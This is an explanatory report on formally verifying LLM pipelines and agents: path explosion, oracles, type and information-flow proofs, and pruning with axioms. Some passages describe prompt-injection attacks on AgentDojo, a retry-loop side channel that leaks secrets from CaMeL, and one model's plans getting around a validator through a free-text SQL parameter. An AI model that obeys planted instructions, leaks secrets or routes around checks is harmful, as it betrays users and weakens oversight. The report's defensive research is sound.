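# Formal Verification of LLM Pipelines When Execution Paths Multiply

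## LLM pipelines and why their paths multiply

An LLM pipeline is a program that makes one or more calls to a large language model (LLM), a system that responds to text with text, and uses the answers to decide what to do next. Companies use these pipelines to handle customer mail, prepare insurance approvals and triage server faults. Formal verification means producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written requirement in every run. Engineers have long used it on aircraft, medical devices and other systems where failure is intolerable. Each answer on which a program branches multiplies the number of paths it can take, and checking them one at a time soon becomes impossible. This growth, called path explosion, is an old problem in verification that is acute in LLM pipelines.

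### Pipelines, runs and specifications

A model call is one request to the language model and the answer it returns. In the simplest pipelines, the programmer decides in advance which calls happen and what the code does with each answer. An agent is a pipeline in which the model also chooses the actions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own process. In one of the guide's workflows, a model classifies a customer's query as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and ordinary code sends each kind to its own procedure. The distinction matters greatly for verification because a workflow's branches are in the source code before anything runs, while an agent's plan doesn't exist until the model produces it.

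Sources disagree about whether fixed pipelines or agents that plan as they go are more common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or pilot systems. Sixteen used predefined workflows, some with more than 20 subtasks. In the paper's wider survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, says in passing that agents that plan as they go make up the majority of production deployments, but gives no count. The interviews date from April to November 2025, so practice may have changed since, and they drew partly on the researchers' own contacts. They are still the better evidence, and fixed pipelines are also easier to verify.

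A small fixed pipeline serves as the running example. A shop receives a message from a customer, and the code puts six yes/no questions about it to a model:

- R: does the customer want a refund?
- E: does the customer want an exchange?
- D: did the item arrive damaged?
- N: did the item never arrive?
- B: has the customer already sent the item back?
- L: does the customer threaten legal action?

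If N is yes, the code opens a claim against the carrier for a lost parcel. If D is yes, it issues a return label. The other four answers affect parts of the reply that do not matter here. The specification, a formal statement of what the pipeline must or must never do, has one clause, which forbids opening a carrier claim and issuing a return label for the same message.

A path is one complete sequence of branches that a run can take. Six yes/no answers give 2^6 = 64 paths. Any path where N and D are both yes breaks the specification, whatever the other four answers are. The code allows all 16 of these paths, a quarter of the total.

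Verifying the pipeline means establishing a claim about every run, and it takes some care to say what "every" ranges over. The customer's message varies, and so does the model's answer, even to the same message. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gathers everything that the program's own state does not determine into a single sequence, the oracle trace. It holds the model's outputs, random numbers, clock readings, decisions by human staff, and the order in which several agents get their turn. A property holds of every run if it holds for every such sequence. An oracle, in this usage, is a stand-in for the language model that may return any answer the formal model allows. The shop's oracle may return yes or no to each question, in any combination. (Some authors use the same word for the checker that judges a response, which is nearly the reverse.)

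Testing covers only the runs that someone performs. Suppose one message in a thousand gets a yes to both N and D. A test with 500 independently chosen messages misses the fault with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for bounding what a single call can produce, adds that sampling makes evaluation random, so two runs of the same evaluation can give different conclusions about the same model. Testing in practice is usually less thorough than a 500-message test. Three quarters of the cases Pan and colleagues studied had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In seven of the 20 cases, incomplete evaluation coverage had pushed the team back to expert review.

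*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes verification as a guarantee that the implementation meets its full specification, but acknowledges that it remains rare in production. The guarantee also covers only what the specification states. A proof of the shop's one clause would not rule out the pipeline refunding the wrong person. The specification itself can also be wrong. On one benchmark reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the formal task descriptions that LLMs wrote from plain English had the right meaning.

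### Symbolic execution, solvers and model checking

Symbolic execution is a way of running a program on all its inputs at once. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, illustrate it with a function much like this one:

```
y = x * 2
if y == 12:
    alarm()
```

If x can be any whole number from 1 to a million, a random test has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm. A symbolic execution engine instead gives x a symbol, say α, and carries it through the program. After the first line, y holds the expression 2α. The branch at the second line depends on the value of α, so the engine follows both branches and records the condition for each. One copy of the execution continues under the condition 2α = 12, the other under 2α ≠ 12. Each of these is a path condition, the logical formula that must be true for a run to follow that path.

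*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how a symbolic execution engine keeps three things for every path it explores: the next statement, a symbolic store that maps each variable to an expression, and the path condition π, which starts as "true". An assignment changes the store. A branch on a condition e splits the execution in two, with path conditions π ∧ e and π ∧ ¬e, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

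The engine then calls an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to check whether any input satisfies a path condition. A plain satisfiability (SAT) solver searches for values that make a formula over true/false variables true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and the like. Given 2α = 12, the SMT solver returns α = 6, a test input that triggers the alarm. If the 12 in the program were 13, the solver would report that no whole number fits, and the engine would drop the branch because no run can take it.

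A solver works on the formula it receives, which may differ from the one its user had in mind. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a scheduling example in which a language model writes the constraints for the solver Z3. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday. The first draft encodes those three statements and asks for a common day, but it omits that Emma and Alex are not free on Monday, so Monday is an acceptable answer. Adding the missing exclusions leaves only Tuesday.

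In the shop's pipeline, the symbols stand for the six answers. One of the 64 path conditions is R ∧ ¬E ∧ D ∧ N ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬L, which means the answers are yes to refund wanted, item damaged and item never arrived, and no to the rest. To check the specification, the engine adds N ∧ D to each path condition and passes the result to the solver. For 48 paths, the two contradict each other and the path is safe. For each of the other 16, the solver returns a set of six answers that breaks the rule. As in the scheduling draft, the formula lacks an exclusion, here one that forbids a parcel from both arriving damaged and never arriving. Pruning would supply such exclusions as axioms, provided the model's real answers obey them.

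Model checking addresses the same question by examining states. A state is everything the formal model records at one moment, such as which questions have been answered and how. A transition is a step from one state to the next. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every transition, and looks for a reachable state, or a sequence of states, that violates the specification. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. A model of the shop that records every answer has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 states. Specifications for model checkers usually use temporal logic, a notation for claims about order in time, such as "no payment before approval".

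*Agentproof* (2026) applies the idea to real workflow software. It extracts a graph of steps from workflows built with four common agent frameworks, then checks whether any path can reach a destructive tool or skip a human review that should occur between two sensitive actions. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second because a graph has far fewer nodes than paths, and because *Agentproof* does not analyze the meaning of the model's outputs.

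A method is sound if every system it passes meets the specification in every real run. Baldoni and colleagues pair soundness with completeness, the absence of false alarms, and note that exhaustive symbolic execution has both in theory but is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. If the LLM never answers yes to both N and D, the 16 bad paths are spurious, meaning they exist in the formal model but no real run can take them. Spurious paths waste engineers' time, while a missing path can let a proof succeed despite a real fault. Bailey and Nicholas point out that engines that stop unrolling a loop after a few rounds can miss bugs that appear only in later rounds. The shop faces a similar risk if the LLM replies "unclear" where the code expects yes or no, because that run follows none of the 64 paths and a proof about them does not cover it.

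### Three sources of growth

The first source of multiplying paths is the text generated within one call. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, a short answer of 20 tokens could be any of 100,000^20 = 10^100 strings. A computer that checked a billion strings a second would need 10^91 seconds to check them all. Wadhwa and colleagues represent the possible responses as a tree, with one branch per token at every position, and observe that the number of complete responses grows exponentially with their length. Most of these responses have very little probability, but the unlikely ones include the rare violations that sampling seldom observes.

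The shop avoids nearly all of this growth by accepting only yes or no, so the code handles two values instead of the 10^100 strings the model could have written. Pipelines can't restrict outputs this way if they paste one call's text into the next call's prompt, or if they send the model's own wording to a customer and the specification limits what that wording may contain. Methods for bounding a single call address that problem separately.

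Branches across calls are the second source. With k yes/no answers there are up to 2^k paths, so six answers give up to 64 and 40 give up to about 1.1 trillion. Each added question doubles this maximum, whatever the question is about, so even a small design decision can add a lot of verification work. A pipeline with 20 subtasks, like the larger ones in the interviews, can reach 1,048,576 paths if each subtask ends in a single yes/no decision. Decisions with more options multiply the paths faster. Ten successive five-way routing decisions give up to 5^10, or nearly ten million. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) notes that a few dozen if-statements can already mean trillions of paths.

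Agents increase both the number of choices at each step and the number of steps. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each step has 10^10 possible sequences of actions over ten steps and 10^30 over 30, not counting differences in what the tools return. Dantas and colleagues report that the state space of the model-checking approaches they reviewed grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and that the systems verified in this way handle between 5 and 30 actions. If a loop's exit depends on the model's answer, the number of paths is unbounded unless the code limits the number of rounds.

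The third source is interleaving, the order in which the steps of simultaneous agents take effect. Two agents with m and n steps can interleave in (m+n)!/(m!·n!) ways, which is 924 for six steps each. A third agent with six steps raises the count to 17,153,136. These interleavings multiply with the branches, so two copies of the shop's pipeline that work on the same customer's order have 64 × 64 × 924 = 3,784,704 joint runs.

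The order in which agents act can change the outcome even when every agent does its own job properly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under common management software. A faulty update had left several services on a bad image (an image is the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to list the services, find the bad images and replace them. Agent B had to read the current image of one of those services and create a canary, a trial copy with the same image that would later take a little live traffic. A made its list before the canary existed, and B read the image before A repaired it. B then created the canary, and A fixed only the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image.

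Reduced to those four events (A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates), the case has six possible orders. If A finishes before B starts, B copies a good image. If B finishes before A starts, A finds the canary on its list and repairs it. The other four orders all end with the bad canary. A test that ran the agents one after the other would pass every time because it would cover only the first two orders. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues built to make agents collide, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials.

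Published model-checking runs give a rough idea of when exhaustive search becomes infeasible. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a model with about 2,400 states in which three agents share one document. Its author expects the properties to hold for ten agents but has not verified this and does not claim it. *S-Bus* (2026), which checks a protocol for agents that write to shared text, needed 20,763,484 states for three agents and reports only a reduced model for four. The three-agent state counts differ by a factor of more than 8,000, so the number of agents alone is a poor predictor of the number of states. What the model records about each agent matters at least as much. Neither count includes the text that the agents write. Dantas and colleagues note that checking a composition of several agents is, in general, PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. No known method for PSPACE-complete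 problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. Contracts between agents are one way to avoid building the composition.

### Two literatures with one vocabulary

A search for "LLM", "symbolic execution" and "path explosion" returns two largely separate bodies of work, which Zhang and colleagues label "FMs for LLMs" and "LLMs for FMs", where FM stands for formal methods. This report covers part of the first, proving properties of systems that contain a language model. The second uses language models to help prove or test ordinary code.

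*Agentproof* and *Lean4Agent* (2026) belong to the first group. *Lean4Agent* models agent workflows in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and verifies their consistency under stated assumptions. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, treats an agent as a small typed program with oracle calls and bounded loops, and proves that such loops terminate. This literature is young. Liu argues that existing agent frameworks have no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of what a given configuration does, and that nothing definite can be proved without one. A check of 835 agent configurations from GitHub found 94.1% structurally incomplete by *λ_A*'s rules. That figure should be read with caution, because much of what looked missing from the configuration files was defined elsewhere. The checker's precision was only 54% when it read those files alone, and at least 96% when it also read the surrounding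 Python code.

The second group is larger and older. *LiveFMBench* (2026) lists work that uses language models to write specifications and proofs in the established verification languages Coq, Lean, Dafny, TLA+ and ACSL. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) considers LLMs as an alternative way to reason about program code. In Eslamimehr's system, a model ranks the unexplored branches of a Java program and suggests inputs when the solver gets stuck.

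The two groups of papers differ in whether the finished program contains a language model. The Java program doesn't; the model was only used to test it. If the model suggests a bad input, the engine loses time and may miss a bug, but each suggested input still runs on the real program, which shows what the program does. In the shop's pipeline, a bad answer from the model is itself the behaviour being examined. The word "sound" also has a different meaning in each group. Eslamimehr uses it to mean that each recorded path condition matches a path the program really took. His search stops when the testing budget runs out, so it can be sound in that sense and still miss a violation.

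Methods for ordinary code transfer to LLM pipelines when they need only the branches and their formulas, which covers much of pruning and merging, but they transfer badly when they need to analyze the function that produced the value. Baldoni and colleagues describe a program that branches on the result of an external function the engine cannot trace. The engine can determine which result would flip the branch but not which input would produce it, so it can only try other inputs at random. Every model call in a pipeline creates the same problem. In the shop example, a solver can easily return the answers N = yes and D = yes, but it cannot produce a customer's message that would make the model give them, or prove that no such message exists.

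## Choosing what counts as a branch

A symbolic execution engine cannot trace what happens inside a model call, so whoever builds the formal model has to replace the call with an oracle. The oracle determines which answers are possible, and every answer that makes the code behave differently adds a branch. The choice of oracle therefore largely fixes the number of paths before any solver runs. It also limits the proof, which covers only the answers the oracle can return.

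### Four ways to model a call

The most permissive oracle may return any value of the right type. This can be any string if the pipeline requires text, or any program that passes the compiler's checks if it requires a program. A proof against this oracle still holds if the company changes the model or the prompt, or if customers are hostile, because it doesn't assume the model behaves well. But the oracle also returns answers no real model would give, and these produce spurious paths.

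A more restricted oracle picks from a finite list. In *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, Laurent and Platzer (2025) treat a question to the model as a nondeterministic assignment, which gives a variable any one of its allowed values. The program then unfolds into a search tree, with one subtree for every possible answer and a failure leaf wherever a check in the program fails. Their software searches this tree for a good leaf, such as a program that comes with a valid proof of its own correctness. A verifier has to account for every leaf in the same tree, so a long list of answers requires much more work.

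The proof is sound only if the list also includes replies that the code cannot parse, such as "unclear". If the shop's code hands the message to a person at the first such reply, the six questions give 64 complete paths and 63 that stop early, or 127 in all. If the code records the problem and continues, each question has three outcomes, which gives 3^6 = 729 paths.

A third kind of oracle is a probability distribution over answers. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents with an exact mathematical semantics. When a program requests a reply, the semantics draws one from a distribution that depends on the whole conversation so far, adds it to the conversation, parses it and continues with the result. The semantics records the list of replies drawn in each run and the product of their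 probabilities. Summing these products over all lists that lead to the same final state gives the probability of that state.

Suppose that for some message the shop's model answers yes to N with probability 0.1 and then yes to D with probability 0.01, so the forbidden pair has probability 0.001. An oracle without probabilities can show only that the pair is possible. But a claim about the shop's customers requires knowing the real probabilities and how often each kind of message arrives. Methods that compute probabilities from token distributions can help with single calls, but they can't show how often each kind of message arrives.

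The narrowest option is to replace the model with a fixed function that replays recorded answers, which makes the pipeline an ordinary deterministic program with one path for each recorded message. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a unit test can fix a model's reply and then check exactly what the surrounding function does with it. This is a good way to find errors in the code around the call. But a shop that replays 500 recorded messages has verified only those 500 runs, and a new version of the model may answer the same messages differently.

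The LLMbda interpreter connects these options by taking the oracle as an ordinary argument. The oracle is a function that receives the call number and the conversation so far and returns a reply. A recording is one such function. A theorem about all such functions holds for any replies, and a finite list restricts the replies that the functions may return. Garby and colleagues prove that drawing a function at random, with the model's probabilities, and then running the interpreter gives exactly the outcome probabilities defined by the semantics.

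### Proofs that hold for every oracle

An oracle with unlimited possible answers creates infinitely many paths. A proof can avoid listing the answers by reasoning about something they all share, such as their type or source.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types to restrict what model-written code can do. In its system, ELBA, the model responds with a Haskell program. The developer supplies a prompt, a set of permitted library functions and the type the program must have. The compiler type-checks the program before it runs, and if the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Haskell types describe effects as well as data. A program of type Int can calculate a whole number but cannot touch a file or the network, so a user cannot make an ELBA calculator delete everything on the server. ELBA can also restrict generated code to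 a dialect that closes Haskell's known loopholes.

More specific types can express a developer's own rules. For example, an agent that writes bibliographies must use only entries from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers. The library defines a trusted entry type, and agent code cannot construct values of that type. The only function that produces a trusted entry fetches it from DBLP, and the only function that writes to the bibliography accepts only trusted entries. Every program that passes the type checker therefore follows the rule. On 100 tasks, an agent with a web search tool and no such types got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925.

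Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls. They replace each agent call with ordinary code that queries the oracle, type-checks the program it returns, and either evaluates that program or returns "nothing". The replacement has the same type and makes the same tool calls, so the language's existing guarantee applies to it. Generated programs may themselves call agents, so the proof uses induction on a fixed limit on nesting depth.

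The oracle in this proof can be any computable function, so unlike a real model, it returns the same program whenever it receives the same request. Zhou and colleagues consider this difference irrelevant to the properties they study, and suggest caching answers where determinism matters. The LLMbda oracle also receives the call number, so it can answer a repeated prompt differently.

The LLMbda calculus tracks sources by giving every value a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", which every step of the computation passes on. A reply inherits the label of the conversation that produced it. The main theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs start from inputs that differ only in their secret parts, their public results have the same distribution, except that the secret may affect whether the program finishes. The theorem also implies that untrusted inputs cannot influence results without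 an "untrusted" label, unless the program explicitly relabels them.

The exception for programs that don't finish is defined using distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one, where the missing part is the probability that a run never produces a result. Two such distributions are compatible if a third, with a total of at most one, is at least as large as both at every result. Two runs that always finish must therefore have identical distributions. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distributions can differ by at most 3 percentage points, the average of the two. To find the third distribution, the proof skips every part of the computation that the observer may not see and substitutes a dummy value. The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including programs that run code written by the model, and holds whatever the parser does with a hostile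 reply.

A theorem covers only the parts of a system that the formal model includes. CaMeL, an earlier defence against malicious instructions in data, tracks secrets inside its interpreter but restarts failed attempts from an ordinary Python loop outside it. Whether the interpreter blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker can learn one bit per attempt and use the loop to extract the whole secret, as Garby and colleagues explain. In the LLMbda calculus, the retry loop is part of the program, so the theorem covers it.

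Neither proof depends on what the text means, so neither can guarantee that the text is right. An ELBA calculator must return a whole number, but it may return the wrong one, and a real DBLP entry may have nothing to do with the user's topic. In the shop, neither theorem can rule out yes answers to both N and D, because the contradiction comes from the meaning of the questions.

Garby and colleagues ran into this limit on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had relabelled the file as trusted, which such a task requires. To stop the payment, the agent would have had to judge whether the text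 looked suspicious. The overall score also somewhat overstates how much protection the labels provide, because in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations the agent's plan never included the tool the attack needed.

### Cutting branches in the design

Developers can remove many branches before verification starts if they keep control flow in code. Qi and colleagues describe a task that fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. If a model controls the order of the steps, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. The task takes 17 steps, and if the model can choose any of the eight fetches, a summary or the final report at each step, there are more than 10^16 possible sequences. A loop in code allows only one sequence, although the content of the summaries can still vary.

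When the program needs the model's judgement, the code can have the model choose the next stage from a list, then branch on the answer. For open-ended work, such as looking for security flaws, it can let the model choose each step inside a loop with a maximum length. Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory tasks with no known structure may go better when the model controls the workflow.

Their evidence that structure helps comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Their agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, compared with 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps on the public leaderboard. The two agents may differ in more than what controls the loop, so the gap is only weak evidence for this design choice. The benchmark also measures success on tasks, which does not guarantee anything about every run.

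Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, goes further and has the model assemble a plan from a registry of 25 typed steps for data processing. Each step has a fixed input type, output type and list of required parameters. The model receives the task and the registry and returns a plan. A validator then makes seven checks:

- every step exists in the registry;
- every connection refers to steps in the plan;
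- the types on each connection match;
- the plan has no cycles;
- no step is left unconnected;
- every step after the first has exactly one input;
- all required parameters are present.

A plan runs only if it passes every check. A compiler then joins prewritten pieces of Python into a program, and the system does not call the model again.

A chain of five different steps from the registry can take 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600 forms before type constraints rule any out. PlanCompiler checks only the plan that the model produced.

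Harikumar tested the system on 300 tasks in six sets of 50. Four sets contained progressively longer pipelines, a fifth concentrated on traps such as missing values and wrong column types, and the sixth used SQL to move data in and out of a database. GPT-4o-mini wrote the plans. The baselines, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote Python freely from the same task descriptions, with 40 seconds to run each program. Every system attempted each task three times, and a task counted as a success only if the output met every criterion on all three attempts. The table gives the number of successes.

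| Task set | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 steps | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| 5–8 steps | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| 8–10 steps | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 10 or more steps | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| Schema traps | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| SQL round trips | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| All 300 | 278 | 202 | 187 |

PlanCompiler also cost the least, at $0.36 for the whole suite against $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. The comparison favours it in some respects, though. Harikumar designed the tasks to fit the registry, and the test software repaired malformed connections before validation by chaining the steps in the order listed. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving a column of counts a name other than "count", which PlanCompiler's own aggregation step always uses. Thirteen of PlanCompiler's 22 failures were also missing that column name. If naming was the only fault in all these cases,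 accepting other names would still leave PlanCompiler clearly ahead, with about 291 successes to 246, a lead of 45 tasks instead of 76.

In all 13 naming failures, the model bypassed a constraint by writing the count into a free-text SQL parameter instead of using the aggregation step. These plans still passed all seven checks because the validator confirms that a query is present but does not examine what it does. The other nine failures were type errors involving the database, and the validator caught them before anything ran.

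PlanCompiler supports only single chains, with no conditional steps and no step used twice, so each plan has one path. These results therefore don't show that the approach scales to branching pipelines. PlanCompiler could not represent the shop's pipeline, which takes different steps depending on the answers.

### Reducing text to a label

The table shows the effect of the answer's format over five successive calls, where each answer can change what the code does next. The last column adds one outcome per call for an unreadable reply and assumes that the run continues after it.

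| Answer format | Outcomes per call | Paths over five calls | With unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2 | 32 | 243 |
| One of ten labels | 10 | 100,000 | 161,051 |
| Free text | unlimited | unbounded | unbounded |

At a millisecond per path, a solver would check the 32 yes/no paths in 32 milliseconds and the 100,000 label paths in 100 seconds. Ten calls with ten labels each would take about 116 days. A length limit makes the number of free-text paths finite but still too large to check path by path. With 10^100 possible strings per 20-token answer, five answers allow 10^500 combinations.

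Free text adds this many branches only if something depends on its content. When the code just stores an answer or forwards it to a customer, one symbol can stand for every possible string, and the call adds no branch. If the text goes into the prompt of a later call, any difference in wording may change the later answer. The formal model can still allow any of the answers listed for that later call, but it then ignores the connection between the two calls.

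A short list of categories also limits what an attacker can do. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that reads an untrusted email, has a model sort it into one of a few categories, and uses the category as the subject of its reply. With n categories, the sender can influence the subject by at most log2 n bits, which is one bit for a yes/no answer and about 3.3 for ten categories. The sender can't insert their own text into the subject. Even one bit can do damage if something important depends on it, such as whether the shop issues a return label.

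A label omits every distinction that isn't on the list. A customer who writes "the box came, but it was empty" has received a parcel but not the item. The shop's questions don't cover this case, so the model must still answer yes or no to D and N, and the verifier receives only those answers.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines this loss precisely, using a projection, π, that keeps only the properties of a result that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). The paper's example is a coding agent that adds a check for invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment service. The projection keeps properties such as test results, new dependencies and interface changes, and ignores how the code is written. Two runs with quite different code can therefore count as equivalent, while a run that adds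 an unapproved library fails. But the requirement does not state whether the service should accept lowercase IBANs, so one version may accept them and another refuse them, and the two still count as equivalent. A proof about the projected results cannot reveal this difference until someone adds it to the requirement and the tests.

Mandl and colleagues also use the projection to decide where variation should end. In what they call a controlled variation space, the model may make any number of calls and try different approaches, but the rest of the process uses the result only after it passes an exit check. The developer sets the check's conditions before the run and keeps them out of the agent's reach. A verifier can then treat a long series of calls as a single branch whose outcomes are "rejected" and the different projections that the check accepts. The method fails if the agent acts on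 the outside world before the check, since rejecting the result can't recall an email or undo a payment. Those actions need their own check beforehand. Mandl and colleagues support the proposal with a worked example but don't measure how much it saves.

### Recognizing a bad choice

A formal model is too coarse when every reported violation is spurious. The usual symptom is a long list of violations with a single cause, such as the shop's 16 bad paths. If those violations are spurious, the formal model is missing an axiom.

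Sometimes a model lacks a distinction that the code needs. If the shop replaced N and D with one question, "is there a problem with the delivery?", a yes would no longer show whether the code should open a claim or issue a return label. If the formal model allowed either action, or both, verification would report violations that no axiom about the answer could remove. The developer would have to split the question again.

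Run-time policies have a similar problem when they classify data by its source alone. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that reduces an agent's privileges as soon as it reads any untrusted data. They made the agents obey the planted instructions, to simulate the worst case, and ran 735 attacks on each of four models. With the policy on, no attack succeeded; the benchmark flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs, but a manual review found no violations. Without the policy, each model resisted between 425 and 621 attacks. The policy also blocked legitimate work: Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks instead of 523, and Opus 4.8 completed 312 instead of 557. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a strict filter is still useful because people then need to approve only the actions it blocks.

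A formal model is too fine when the check never finishes, probably because the model includes detail that isn't in the specification. The shop's rule concerns only N and D, so a model with just those two answers has four paths instead of 64, and one of the four is bad. Also recording the wording of the shop's apology would make the number of paths unbounded and prove nothing more about the rule.

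Removing detail is safe only if the formal model still allows everything the real program can do. Suppose the shop changed its code to ask about damage only when the customer wants a refund. A verifier who dropped R would have to let any run either include the damage question or skip it. This might add spurious paths but would keep all the real ones. If the verifier instead assumed that R is always no, the model would lose every run in which the code asks about damage, and the proof would pass without covering the fault.

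## Removing contradictory branches with axioms

The shop's 16 bad paths survive because the formal model allows a parcel to both arrive damaged and never arrive. An axiom, which is a statement the verifier assumes is true in every run, can forbid this combination. The verifier then prunes, or drops, any branch whose path condition contradicts the axioms.

### The pruning procedure

In ordinary code, the program's own calculations make some paths contradictory. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), which writes tests for such code, uses Z3 to set those paths aside. In an LLM pipeline, each answer is a new symbol to which the oracle can assign any value, so no two answers contradict each other until the verifier adds axioms.

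With axioms, the engine tests each branch as it reaches it:

```
explore(π, questions):
    if no questions remain:
        check the specification on π
    else:
        q = the next question
        for each answer a that q allows:
            if solver(axioms ∧ π ∧ (q = a)) ≠ "unsatisfiable":
                explore(π ∧ (q = a), the remaining questions)
```

At each question, the engine adds one possible answer to the path condition π. It drops the branch only if the solver proves that the updated π and the axioms cannot both hold. Solvers sometimes run out of time and return "unknown". The engine must then keep the branch, even though it may be spurious, because dropping it could lose a real path.

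Some methods that share the name lack this guarantee. Bailey and Nicholas describe engines that use heuristics to discard "low-value" paths, which is fine when looking for bugs but makes a proof unsound. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) translates reasoning problems into logic. Its "paths" are candidate translations, and it discards any for which the solver finds no answer or more than one.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) runs nearly the same test on plans that an agent writes before it acts. A plan is a graph of states joined by tool calls. For each state s, the verifier keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes every situation in which the plan can reach s. Each transition adds its branch condition and the tool's postcondition, a guarantee about the tool's result that serves as an axiom. If nothing satisfies Σ(s), the plan can never reach s. A pruning engine would drop that state, but Soteria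 rejects the plan and prompts the LLM to repair it.

Soteria also checks that at least one outgoing branch is open in every situation that Σ(s) allows. The shop would fail this check if its formal model allowed the reply "unclear".

The earlier the engine finds a contradiction, the more work it saves. With k yes/no questions, a prefix of d answers begins 2^(k−d) complete paths, and dropping the prefix removes them all. If the shop's engine takes the questions in the order R, E, D, N, B, L, the axiom "never arrived implies not damaged" takes effect at the fourth question. Four prefixes contradict it, one for each combination of R and E, and dropping each prefix removes 2^(6−4) = 4 paths. The engine could remove the same 16 paths with a single contradiction at depth 2 if N and D came first, but it would have to find 16 contradictions if they came last.

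The engine ends with 48 paths whatever the order of the questions. It makes 96 solver queries with N and D first, 102 in the order above, and 126 with N and D last, the same number as with no axioms. The verifier can choose the order because the shop's code gets answers to all six questions before it acts. The verifier has less choice if a program reaches some questions only after certain answers.

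The solver also accounts for questions the engine hasn't reached, accepting a prefix only if at least one complete set of answers extends it. If the solver always reaches a decision, the engine never follows a prefix that can't be completed, so the number of queries is at most 2k times the number of surviving paths. If the axioms require exactly one yes among 20 answers, the engine makes 420 queries instead of 2,097,150.

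### Three axioms for the shop

The table adds three axioms to the shop's formal model one at a time.

| Axiom added | Paths left | Paths that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 |
| Never arrived implies not damaged: N → ¬D | 48 | 0 |
| Never arrived implies not sent back: N → ¬B | 40 | 0 |
| Not both refund and exchange: ¬(R ∧ E) | 30 | 0 |

If N is no, D and B can take any of four combinations. If N is yes, both must be no. That makes five combinations of N, D and B, and the other three answers are free, so 5 × 8 = 40 paths remain after the first two axioms. The refund axiom allows three of the four combinations of R and E, and the last answer is still free, so 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 paths remain.

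The refund axiom is false. A customer who writes "refund me or send another" wants either one, so the correct answers to R and E are both yes. The axiom removes ten paths that real messages can produce. This is harmless for the shop's one-clause specification, which concerns only carrier claims and return labels. But suppose the shop adds a clause that forbids issuing both a refund and a replacement for the same message, while the code issues a refund whenever R is yes and ships a replacement whenever E is yes. Ten of the 40 paths break the new clause, and the axiom removes exactly those ten. The engine then reports a proof even though the code can send a customer both a refund and a replacement.

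The other two axioms are safer, but they hold only if each message concerns a single parcel. A customer whose first parcel went missing and whose replacement arrived broken could truthfully answer yes to both N and D. The model's answers may violate an axiom even if it is true of every customer, so they need a separate check.

Comparing an axiom with a description that someone else wrote can reveal that the axiom is too strong. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds compliance tests for tool-using agents, generates a set of checks and a model of the agent's world, then uses Z3 to look for sequences of events that one permits and the other excludes. If the checks permit a sequence that the world model excludes, the world model may be too restrictive or the checks too weak. The shop could do the same with a list of messages that its support staff expect the pipeline to handle. The list would probably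 include "Refund me or send another", and the answers for that message would contradict the refund axiom. The solver can't determine which side is wrong, so someone has to read the message.

### Why the saving depends on the shape of the axioms

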